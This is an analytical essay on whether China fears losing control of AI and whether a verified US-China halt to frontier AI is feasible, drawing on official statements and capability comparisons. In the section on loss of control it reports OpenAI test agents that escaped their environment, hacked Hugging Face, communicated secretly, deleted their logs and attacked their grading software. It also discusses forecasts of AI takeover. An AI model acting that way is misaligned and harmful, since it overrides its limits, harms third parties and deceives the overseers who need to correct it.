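# China's fear of losing control of AI and the prospects for a verified US-China stop to the frontier race

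## The claim that China will never agree, and where the two countries stand

American companies build the world's most capable general-purpose AI systems, called frontier AI, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. Both governments count on the technology for economic and military strength. Officials and researchers in both countries have begun to warn about loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. One proposed answer is a verified stop, in which Washington and Beijing would agree to halt development beyond set limits and each would have ways to detect violations by the other.

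Americans who oppose a stop, or any slowdown, often argue that China would not slow down, so American restraint would only give China the lead. If that is right, there is little point in discussing what an agreement might contain. Some of the people who would have to negotiate an agreement believe this argument.

### Who makes the claim and who disputes it

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the argument on 8 September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress (2026) quoted the remark in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* to argue against it. Bessent added at the same event that if China pulled away in AI, nothing else would matter, including the American defence budget, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*.

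President Trump rejected a slowdown the following week, telling reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). He argued that the United States leads and should keep leading, not that Beijing would refuse a deal. His argument counts against a slowdown only if the United States would be slowing down alone. He also called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax" in social media posts (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. The Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, reported Johnson's remark in an article that cited experts who said both sides of the American debate want to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

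Some people who take the dangers seriously make a milder version of the claim. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called in September for slower development and an attempt to coordinate with China. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described stopping or pausing as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, told a forum in mid-September that "you cannot do safety from second place." In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) thought even Amodei's proposal conceded too much. Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Xi Jinping's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025 were evidence that the Communist Party is mobilising vast resources to catch up with and surpass the United States.

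The most careful sceptic is probably Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden. Remler grants that the Party would dislike an uncontrollable AI that undermined its rule. But he told the Los Angeles Times (*AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington*) that it would be "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing sees this as an international problem in need of a negotiated solution, particularly while it believes it is behind. Quotations from worried Chinese officials therefore don't refute his argument.

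Critics of the claim give different reasons for doubting it. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, called the impossibility of cooperation a "prevailing assumption" and noted that American companies seem to face the fiercest pressure from one another. The Center for American Progress based its argument on the Chinese Communist Party's interest in its own survival. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argued that Chinese advances made collaboration the rational American response. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* suggested that Trump's taste for bilateral deals might create an opening. The newsletter ChinAI, in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, compared Anthropic's views on China to religious dogma.

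ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* raises a different objection, that the United States might keep its lead even if China carried on. Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models and methods, so slower American progress would leave them less to learn from. On this argument, Washington could regulate its own companies without an agreement, which would make the claim about China less important, though not false.

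### Five propositions in one

"China will never agree" runs together at least five statements:

1. Beijing does not fear loss of control.
2. Beijing would rather race than stop.
3. Nobody could check whether China was complying.
4. China would cheat.
5. China would not sign.

Each claim needs its own evidence, because a person can accept one and reject another. Chinese leaders' speeches, their rules and the research they pay for are evidence of what they fear. Whether they would rather race depends on that fear, but also on what they expect to happen if they lose. A government might race despite being badly frightened if it expected the other side to, or welcome an agreement that held back a stronger rival even if it had no worries about rogue AI. Checking compliance is a technical problem of tracking chips and data centres and finding hidden projects, and it would be just as hard if the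 suspect were the United States. The case for expecting China to cheat rests on its conduct under earlier agreements and on how much it could gain before anyone noticed. Whether Beijing would sign depends on the terms, and the best evidence of what it would accept is how it behaves in talks.

The people who use the claim rely on different parts of it. Bessent's remark concerns China's preference for racing. The Los Angeles Times reported that other senior American officials doubt anyone could verify or enforce a deal. *Before parity*, in China Books Review, cites China's record of cyber espionage as a high barrier to trust, which bears on whether China would cheat. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, rejects the conclusion that safety measures would cause America to lose the race, but it holds that the Chinese do not really believe in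 superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. If so, they would have less reason to fear it.

Bessent's sentence is also ambiguous. "The Chinese won't pause" may mean that China would carry on if the United States stopped alone, or that it would carry on even if both had promised to stop and each could watch the other. The first is easy to believe of almost any competitor, and a Chinese official could quote Trump's own statements to show that the Americans won't pause. Only the second reading counts against a verified stop, and it needs much more evidence than Bessent offered.

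Even people who say China will never agree to a stop don't rule out every kind of agreement. By November, Bessent was preparing a US-China dialogue on testing advanced models and keeping human judgment in command, ChinaTechNews reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### Loss of control, recursive self-improvement and pacing

When people speak of losing control of AI, most now have in mind an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing a new model through some 700 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents broke out of their test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, they had found a way to communicate secretly and had edited and deleted their activity logs, and OpenAI learned of the break-out from Hugging Face. Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier*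 that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the software that was grading them.

People did regain control, and the damage was small. Amodei worries about the same behaviour in a more capable system. He wrote that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet. This is a forecast by the head of one AI company, and others in the industry disagree, including Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia and considers the dangers overblown. Still, the July episode contains the elements of a serious loss of control on a small scale. The agents pursued something nobody had asked for and hid it, and the people in charge did not know.

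Recursive self-improvement is the process by which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines the full form as an AI designing and developing its own successor with no human help, and said AI had not reached that point. By September, Amodei was using the term for something already under way, since AI was doing a growing share of the work of building the next generation and progress had sped up sharply over the summer.

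Much of the argument between the two countries depends on recursive self-improvement. Taking it seriously strengthens both the case for racing and the case for stopping. Many researchers believe that the first company to master it could pull so far ahead that no competitor would ever catch up. But it could also carry AI beyond human oversight, and Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk from AI, calls it the most likely "point of no return".

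Pacing means slowing frontier development without halting it, so that work on safety can keep up, whereas a verified stop would forbid development past a certain point. Amodei says explicitly that pacing "does not mean halting model training". More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support international efforts at pacing, but the letter did not define the mechanism.

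*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a treaty that caps the computing power used to train a model. Such a cap would halt the growth of training runs, but models would keep improving through better data and algorithms. To stop AI capabilities from advancing, a treaty would have to restrict more than computing power.

A government that refuses to halt might still agree to slow down, so evidence that China won't pause does not settle whether it would accept pacing. Pacing may be a smaller concession for Beijing, but it could be harder to verify. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that a data centre where an AI is training its own successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes.

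### The gap between American and Chinese developers

Finke notes that an agreement's appeal to either side may depend heavily on how far apart they are in the race. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI are also competing. Their main Chinese competitors are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. The American companies mostly keep their best models closed, while the Chinese ones tend to publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

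Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of capability. Since 2023, every model at the top of that index has been American. Chinese models have reached the same level an average of seven months later, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. The comparison only covers models through December 2025, and measurements made in 2026 disagree with one another.

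The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that Chinese models were catching up. It put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested V4-Pro, but put it about eight months behind and concluded that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that the American agency probably had a political agenda, and noted that an independent index showed the gap holding fairly steady. Epoch AI found in the spring that the best open-weight models from any country had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. ChinaTalk more recently estimated that China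 is six to seven months behind.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Within hours of its launch in July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top a widely watched coding leaderboard. The British and American institutes then tested how far it could get towards a working attack using each of 41 known security flaws in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent and the leading American models 76.2 percent. The American models gained full control of the target on 20 of the 41 tasks and Kimi K3 on none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average and the American models 28.5. A single estimate of the gap in months doesn't show differences of this size, and offensive hacking is one of the abilities that worry both governments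 most.

*Before parity* reports that Amodei expected Chinese and open-source developers to match Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed both capitals in the spring of 2026, within six to twelve months. The American frontier will have advanced by then, so matching Mythos would not mean matching the best American models. All the comparisons also cover only models that outsiders can test. The July incidents involved internal models, so the true American lead may be larger than the published figures. A lag in months also means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster, and seven months of development in late 2026 probably brings more improvement than seven months did in 2023.

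Chinese developers trail American ones by more in resources than in results. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training SpaceXAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or arithmetic operations, and that training Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took 1.5 × 10²⁵, about a thirtieth as much. In May the Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI was valued at nearly $800 billion, compared with about $20 billion for leading Chinese developers that had gone public. American export controls on advanced chips add to the Chinese developers' shortage of resources.

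Chinese companies make up part of the difference by following American ones closely. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September, American security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others of doing this on a huge scale. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it had no one to follow.

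A gap of this size is small enough for Americans to fear that a slowdown would erase it. Beijing may see it as large enough that a stop would lock China into second place.

### How much weight a Chinese statement carries

Most evidence about what Beijing wants comes from statements, and American reports often attribute these to "China" even though the speakers have very different standing. Xi Jinping's statements carry the most weight because he is general secretary of the Communist Party and lower officials follow his line. He makes many of his statements on technology at Politburo study sessions, where the top leaders hear an expert lecture and Xi then sets out the Party's position. Formal Party and government documents carry similar weight. Ministers and ministries come next. They speak with authority only within their own field, and a spokesperson answering a journalist is usually repeating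 an agreed position. Official advisers may have influence and know what leaders are considering, but they cannot commit the government to anything. Scholars' statements indicate which opinions are acceptable to express publicly and sometimes which are gaining support.

The authority of state media is harder to judge. The Global Times is often harsher than the diplomats. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, has no formal rank, yet many analysts took its post on AI before the September talks as a signal of China's conditions.

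Whether China appears hostile or eager to cooperate on AI can depend on who is quoted. In the four days after Amodei's first essay appeared on 12 September, the Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". A Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, complained of "fearmongering" and said that confrontation would disrupt global governance of AI, as KPBS reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). But Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the two countries had a growing need to cooperate on AI. Shortly before, Victor Gao, the vice-president of a Chinese think tank, who does not speak for the government, had said that China would never let any country dominate AI. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* ran his remark beside warnings from Bessent, who does speak for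 his government as US Treasury Secretary.

An official's rank shows how far a statement binds other officials, but not whether it is sincere or what it means. Chen Yixin, who heads China's main spy agency as minister of state security, published an article on AI on 13 September. The Los Angeles Times described it as a warning that runaway AI could threaten Party control, and an American official told the newspaper that it matched private thinking in Xi's government. The Associated Press, in a report carried by Boston 25 News, instead emphasized Chen's argument that people "with ulterior motives" could use AI against China's political security. The kind of agreement Beijing would want depends on whether it fears enemies using AI or AI that nobody controls.

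## What Chinese leaders have said about losing control of AI

Chinese officials have promised since at least 2018 to keep AI "controllable" (kekong, 可控), a word they use constantly. Foreigners sometimes take the promise as evidence that Beijing fears losing control of AI. A related word, shikong (失控), means "out of control". Xi Jinping is first known to have used it about AI specifically on 17 July 2026.

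### Kekong and shikong

Kekong does not specify who should control what. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, points out that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She was commenting on Xi's July speech in *Forum: Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, published by DigiChina, a Stanford University website about Chinese technology policy.

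Xi used "controllable" in two senses in one speech in April 2025. According to a summary by the state news agency Xinhua, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he first called for an "autonomously controllable" system of AI chips and software. Graham Webster, DigiChina's editor, explains in DigiChina's *Forum: Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* that this phrase means freedom from troublesome foreign dependence or interference. A few paragraphs later, Xi called for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable. It is unclear from that sentence whether he was worried about a chatbot that criticises the Party, a system that hackers take over or a model that resists its operators. "Safe" is ambiguous too, because the Chinese word anquan (安全) also means "secure".

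Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, used the slogan "safe, reliable, and controllable" in an April 2025 essay. The Chinese organisation Concordia AI wrote in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that this suggested concern about loss of control. The slogan is weak evidence of that concern, because it was already more than six years old.

Shikong is better evidence of worry because it refers to a failure of control. But it is an ordinary word that Chinese speakers also use for a skidding car or a spreading epidemic, and it doesn't imply that the thing out of control has aims of its own. A government that fears shikong might be worried that criminals will use AI in ways the police can't contain, or that the technology will spread faster than regulators can follow. Arcesati thinks that in Xi's speech the word probably refers to AI systems that misbehave.

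### From the 2017 plan to the 2024 plenum

Histories of Chinese AI policy usually start with the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017, in which the government set targets for development and governance up to 2030. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, dates China's willingness to engage on global AI governance from this plan. But that willingness doesn't by itself show that China fears losing control of AI, because a country that hopes to lead in a technology will want to help write its rules whether or not it fears the technology.

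The Politburo held its first study session on AI on 31 October 2018. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, writing for DigiChina, found that the formula "safe, reliable, and controllable" was already in use there. The wording of such sessions is deliberate. ChinaTalk describes months of preparation and up to three rehearsals for the expert lecturer, and says the sessions usually serve to broadcast views the leader already holds. A phrase in the published summary is therefore good evidence of the Party's line, but outsiders normally see only that summary, and Xi may have used phrases that it omits.

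At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, on 18 July 2023, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said the technology must not become a "runaway horse" (Reuters, *China says AI should not become a 'runaway horse'*). MIRI quotes him as also wanting to make sure that "mankind has the ability to press the stop button at critical moments."

The stop button is close to what AI researchers mean by control, but Zhang did not propose that anyone press it or discuss who would hold it if the system belonged to another country. In the same passage he called for preventing autonomous machines from killing, so he was thinking at least partly of weapons. MIRI also leaves out his complaint, in the same remarks, that "a certain developed country" was setting up "exclusive clubs" and barriers to hold back others' technology (South China Morning Post, *China hits out at 'a certain country'*). As an ambassador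 at the Security Council, Zhang was delivering his government's position, but he ranked far below the leaders who set it.

Three months later, on 18 October 2023, Xi himself announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the full text, warns of "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges". It also includes a call to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", which later speeches echo.

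That clause is an instruction to the organisations that research and develop AI. It is listed alongside more explainable systems and more accurate data, and governments accept no limits themselves. Shortly before it, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls for making AI available to the public under open-source terms and opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. Zhang had combined much the same points in July. Beijing has regularly coupled its warnings about AI with a demand that others stop restricting China's access to it.

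In July 2024, the Party resolved to "institute oversight systems to ensure AI safety", in Wagner and Zhou's translation. The resolution came from the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Central Committee that sets policy for years ahead, and is one of the Party's most authoritative documents. The phrase committed the bureaucracy to building these systems but did not specify what danger they were meant to prevent. Nine months later, ChinaTalk judged that the commitment had not yet produced substantive results.

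### Reckless competition and unprecedented risks

Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang came closer than any Chinese leader before him to describing a race as the danger. He is one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top body. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025, he said that if "reckless competition among countries" continued, "then we will see a 'gray rhino'", meaning a large and obvious threat that people ignore until it hits them. MIRI took the English wording from a C-SPAN video. Ding wanted rules negotiated through the United Nations so that AI would become "Ali Baba's treasure cave" and not a "Pandora's Box".

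Ding's remarks are useful evidence on whether Beijing would rather race than stop, because he blamed competition itself and not just bad actors. But the words MIRI quotes don't mention AI escaping control, and a government in second place can easily call the one in front "reckless". MIRI also shortened the passage, and the wording comes from a live interpreter, so it is weak evidence for fine distinctions.

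The Politburo discussed AI again on 25 April 2025, after DeepSeek's models had drawn worldwide attention. Xi said that AI brought an unprecedented opportunity for development and also "unprecedented risks and challenges", Xinhua reported. Wagner and Zhou noted that Chinese leaders had not called the risks unprecedented before, and that the summary of the meeting gave safety a whole paragraph, where such documents usually give it a sentence or two. Xi also called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies.

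He did not specify the risks, or Xinhua did not report them. Its summary does not mention language models, superintelligence or any particular disaster. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology was struck by how little had changed since 2018. She took the choice of lecturer, the computer vision specialist Zheng Nanning, as a further sign that the Politburo had no special interest in the newest systems. ChinaTalk, however, pointed out that both experts who had briefed the Politburo on AI had spoken publicly about its dangers, and thought the new language resembled the thinking of China's safety-minded scientists.

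People on both sides of the American debate can cite this session. In Senate testimony, Chhabra treated it as a mobilisation to overtake the United States, and Xi did speak of winning superiority in AI. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called it Xi's most direct acknowledgment of safety concerns to date. Both descriptions are accurate, and Xi evidently saw no contradiction. Johanna Costigan, then at the Paulson Institute, warned against assuming that the Party would forgo human-level AI for fear of being unable to control it. Costigan expected Beijing to promote such systems and look for new ways to govern them.

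ChinaTalk checked the Chinese and found that at the session Xi had called AI an "international public good", which Xinhua's English service mistranslated as "global public good". Singer and AI Safety in China had both emphasized the mistranslated phrase, which international safety researchers had also used. But Xi was referring to the benefits of AI, whereas the researchers meant that safety is a public good. The phrase is therefore much weaker evidence of shared concern than it appeared.

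Premier Li Qiang, who ranks second in the Party, spoke in similar terms that July at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. He warned that countries had to weigh development against security risks and urgently needed a global consensus, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025). He also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai.

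### Technology out of control, January 2026

Xi used the word shikong at another Politburo study session, on 30 January 2026, but the public did not learn of it for four months. In the official summary, which the Washington think tank CSIS translated as *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping* (2026), Xi only asks officials to "guard against related risks". On 31 May, CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international channel, announced that the Party journal Qiushi would publish the speech the next day. In that fuller version, *前瞻布局和发展未来产业*, Xi (2026) told officials to prepare for new kinds of risk. He listed jishu shikong (技术失控), or technology out of control, first, followed by ethical lapses and the misuse of data.

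Xi's speech was about "future industries" in general. *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi, 2026), an English translation of most of the speech, lists quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, sixth-generation mobile networks and "embodied intelligence", meaning AI in robots and other machines. So technology out of control could refer to an engineered microbe as easily as to a robot. The passage is the last of five points, and most of the others are about getting these industries to grow.

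An official summary reduced "technology out of control" to "related risks". The public accounts of the earlier sessions, in 2018 and 2025, are also summaries, so Xi may have spoken about loss of control at either one. Careful analysts therefore refer to his first *known* mention of it.

On 8 July 2026 Xi addressed some 4,300 scientists and officials in Beijing. According to the Chinese text in Hubei Daily (2026), he said near the end that AI and other frontier technologies were coming into use ever faster and that their "double-edged sword" effect was increasingly apparent. Xinhua's English report, *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026), omits that sentence and keeps only a call for "security and controllability". Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, described the change in tone as a shift from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong"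 in *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026).

The Chinese wording partly supports that reading, since an effect can only become more apparent if it has already begun. But the double-edged sword is a stock metaphor, and Xi gave no example of what had gone wrong. He had also told the same audience, in the first of his six points, to concentrate major projects on AI and use it to speed up research.

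### The speech of 17 July 2026

Nine days later Xi gave the keynote address at the World AI Conference, his first appearance there in person. The audience included the UN secretary-general and the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand. Early in the speech he asked how people should get along with machines that think. Towards the end, in the official English version, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance* (Xi, 2026), he said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control."

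The Chinese sentence is stronger than the English in one respect, because it ties the danger to the speed of progress. Xi said that the faster AI advances, the more firmly people must keep it pointed in the right direction, the more precisely they must judge how tightly to regulate it, and the more promptly they must improve measures against shikong (loss of control). Advocates of pacing start from the same premise but conclude that AI should advance more slowly, whereas Xi concluded that safeguards should advance more quickly.

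The grammatical topic of the sentence is "the development of AI technology", so it could be warning about losing control of an AI system or of the technology's whole course, including its misuse and its effects on society. "Loss of control" has become a technical term among English-speaking safety researchers, so people who read only the translation may think the Chinese is more precise than it is.

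Xi dealt with risk at more length in the second of his four main points, where he asked countries to take seriously AI's "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). Inherent risks arise from within the technology, and secondary risks derive from it. Xi gave no examples, but on this reading a model that deceives its operators because of how its developers trained it would be an inherent risk, and widespread unemployment would be a secondary one. The distinction matters because a government that saw people as the only danger would have little reason to mention inherent risks.

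Xi again called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, as he had in April 2025 and January 2026, and for laws to go with them. His description of the danger changed across these speeches. In April 2025 he only called it unprecedented, in January he warned of technology in general getting out of control, and by July he was warning of AI getting out of control, with some of the risk inside the systems themselves. By then, the statement that AI must always remain under human control was nearly three years old.

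In the same paragraph as that commitment, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and "placing one country's security over that of others". He named no country, but the complaint fits American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. He had encouraged open source in his first point, which conflicts somewhat with a fear of losing control. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, nobody can recall every copy, and a stop button does not help a government that does not know where the copies are running.

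Some phrases in the official English translation make the speech sound more cautious than the original. In the translation, Xi says that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". In Chinese, he said that China gives development and security equal weight (发展和安全并重), a standard Party formula. He then compared AI to a fine steed that should run both fast and steadily. Zhang Jun had compared it to a bolted horse in 2023, but Xi evidently wanted AI to keep advancing quickly.

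MIRI's memo quotes the July speech accurately and marks its cuts, but its selection changes the emphasis. It introduces the loss-of-control sentence as a warning that AI "could escape human control", which is MIRI's phrase, not Xi's. It then quotes his wish for a "consensus-based global governance framework". In the full speech, Xi calls for that framework in a different section from the one on risk, and its purpose is to coordinate development strategies, rules and technical standards so that AI benefits more people. The memo omits his remarks on open source and his complaint about national security. It also doesn't show that he spent most of the speech on growth, cultural diversity and help for developing countries.

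Xi also said that people must shape the values of AI with "humanity's common values". The surrounding sentences are about protecting the world's cultures from being eroded. Readers could mistake the phrase for agreement with Western safety researchers about alignment, which is the separate problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

The summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026), keeps the line about human control and the two kinds of risk but drops the new sentence on loss of control. The ministry also cut plenty of other material, so this may have been ordinary condensing, but it did not treat the sentence as the main point.

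### Rival readings of the speech

Arcesati thinks Xi may have become more worried about how AI systems behave, citing the word shikong and the reference to inherent risks, which might mean flaws in the design of models. But Arcesati doubts that this amounts to concern about alignment as the international safety community understands it, and finds no other policy signal that settles the matter.

Arcesati also considers a broader idea of human control. An essay in the Party's leading theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, seemed to extend the term to preserving human judgment and power. On that view, officials who routinely approved whatever an AI recommended would already have lost control, even if the AI had never disobeyed anyone. A government with this worry would want rules on which decisions people may delegate to AI, and would have less reason to care about a limit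 on training more capable models.

Safety used to get a dutiful mention at the end of Chinese leaders' remarks on AI, and Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group links its rise in prominence to the progress of Chinese models. When those models lagged well behind, Lu writes in DigiChina's forum, decision-makers treated their safety as a distant, low priority. Now that the models are nearing the frontier, Lu argues, China wants to be a credible leader in global governance, which requires engaging with dangers that worry other countries. Lu does not claim to know whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. A less cynical version of this explanation is that leaders find dangerous capabilities more alarming when their own country's companies are about to have them.

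Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China put more weight on what China stood to gain. Popular open-source models give China a chance to make other countries dependent on its technology, and the new cooperation organisation, founded in Shanghai that week, competes with Western-led bodies for influence over AI rules. In *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, Vaid (2026) likewise presented the speech as diplomacy meant to challenge American dominance. Schaefer still expected the speech's safety language to lead to tougher testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish.

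Xi's talk of losing control probably reflects some real worry about technology getting out of hand, not only a wish to impress foreigners. He made his January remarks to the Politburo behind closed doors, and the summary issued the next day concealed them. Editors could have added the mention of loss of control before Qiushi printed the speech, but Qiushi is a Chinese journal read mainly by Party officials. The 8 July speech also had a mainly domestic audience. It is far less certain how much of the worry is about AI acting against its operators, and as recently as 2024 Chinese delegates in Geneva dismissed the subject of runaway AI.

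None of this answers Remler's objection that a worried Beijing might still see no need for a negotiated solution. In the speeches from April 2025 onward, Xi mostly proposes remedies for AI risk that a government can carry out alone. For international rules, he asks for shared frameworks and standards, and in July 2026 he added that the United Nations should have an important role. In that speech he neither proposed nor ruled out a ceiling on capabilities, a pause or inspections.

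A leader's phrase can still have consequences in China that it would not have elsewhere, because officials can cite it to justify new work. ChinaTalk gives the example of blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies. The industry ministry's 2021 blockchain guidelines quoted a 2019 Politburo study session. Xi's words on loss of control may be quoted in rules in the same way. When Lu wrote in July, China still mainly regulated AI applications and placed only modest requirements on the underlying models.

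## Why uncontrolled AI would threaten Communist Party rule

Chinese leaders' speeches are an uncertain guide to what they fear, so some advocates of an agreement argue from the Communist Party's interests instead. The Party wants to stay in power, and an AI that nobody controlled could take that power away. If this is right, Beijing has to prevent such an AI out of self-interest, which Americans can count on without trusting China's goodwill.

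### The argument from self-interest

The argument has four steps:

1. The Party's first aim is to keep its monopoly of power.
2. A sufficiently capable AI that no one could correct, restrain or shut down would end that monopoly.
3. It would do so whether a Chinese or an American company had built it.
4. The Party therefore has a reason to stop anyone from building it, its own country's companies included.

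Hardly anyone disputes that the Party wants above all to stay in power. A New York Times report by Lily Kuo, which Infobae carried in Spanish, described this as the government's longstanding top priority. Chinese officials call it political security, meaning the safety of Party rule and the political system.

The argument that uncontrolled AI would threaten Party rule rests on the Party's monopoly on power. The Party does not accept independent centres of power in China, even friendly ones. An AI that ignored orders would be such a centre if it ran a power grid or had spread through government networks, even if it was not trying to overthrow the Party. Such an AI would have to be more capable than the agents that OpenAI lost control of in July 2026, which people managed to stop.

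An uncontrolled AI system could threaten the Party wherever it was built, because software crosses borders. The OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test, and a stronger swarm might get into Chinese networks in the same way. Winning the race wouldn't protect the Party either if Chinese engineers couldn't control the winning system. The argument therefore supports an agreement as well as strict rules at home, since China can regulate Alibaba but not OpenAI.

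The Center for American Progress makes a similar argument. Connor Leahy of ControlAI makes an argument that is not specific to China. He told the Los Angeles Times that people cannot control AI even now and that it keeps getting stronger and more autonomous. He wants Washington to push for mutual monitoring, so that the US and China can each verify that the other is not pursuing recursively self-improving machines. The newspaper wrote that building superintelligence could mean "ceding sovereignty, rather than entrenching it" for both countries.

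The Party may have more to lose than an elected government. An American president expects to hand over power within eight years, but the Party intends to govern indefinitely, so even a small chance of losing power for good should weigh heavily with it.

But the American government also has an interest in not being displaced by a machine, yet its president calls the danger a hoax. An interest affects policy only if the people in charge believe the threat is real and fairly near. Before the July incident, AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had accepted that people could lose control of human-level AI, but had ranked this as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it was unlikely to happen soon. Leaders who agreed would have a motive for a stop but no urgency. They might also trust their own engineers to keep control, and want only the Americans to stop.

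### Three fears with different remedies

The Party could feel threatened by AI in at least three ways, and only one of them leads clearly to an agreement with Washington.

One fear is that AI could escape everyone's control. This gives China and the United States a reason to stop together, because neither can protect itself by holding back alone. Strict Chinese rules would make an escape from a Chinese laboratory less likely, but they would not reduce the risk from American laboratories.

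Another fear is that American AI will work exactly as its owners intend and let the United States dominate China. Leaders with this fear might welcome a stop if they expected to stay behind, since it would halt the Americans before their lead became decisive. They might race harder if they thought they could catch up, or if they expected the Americans to cheat. Their choice would also depend on what each side expected to gain or lose.

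The Party also fears that opponents, such as dissidents, criminals or foreign intelligence agencies, will use AI against it. In this case the AI would be doing what its users told it to. The remedies are censorship and surveillance, which need no treaty, and China already has many such controls. Its main regulation on generative AI, issued in 2023, requires companies to prevent output that "incites subversion of state power", according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. In practice, developers must also keep politically sensitive material out of their training data. Law (2026) writes in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that powerful AI systems now support the censors' work. This gives a government worried about hostile users a reason to want better AI of its own.

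Chinese statements often combine these fears. The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, best known abroad for its line on human control, also opposes using an advantage in AI technology to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' political systems. That objection covers both American dominance and hostile use. The fears can also overlap in practice, for example if hackers released an AI and then lost control of it.

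### Chen Yixin's article

An article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, is useful for judging which fear matters most, because his job is to protect the Party from its enemies. It appeared on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine run by China's internet regulator. Cowhig (2026) translated it into English in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*.

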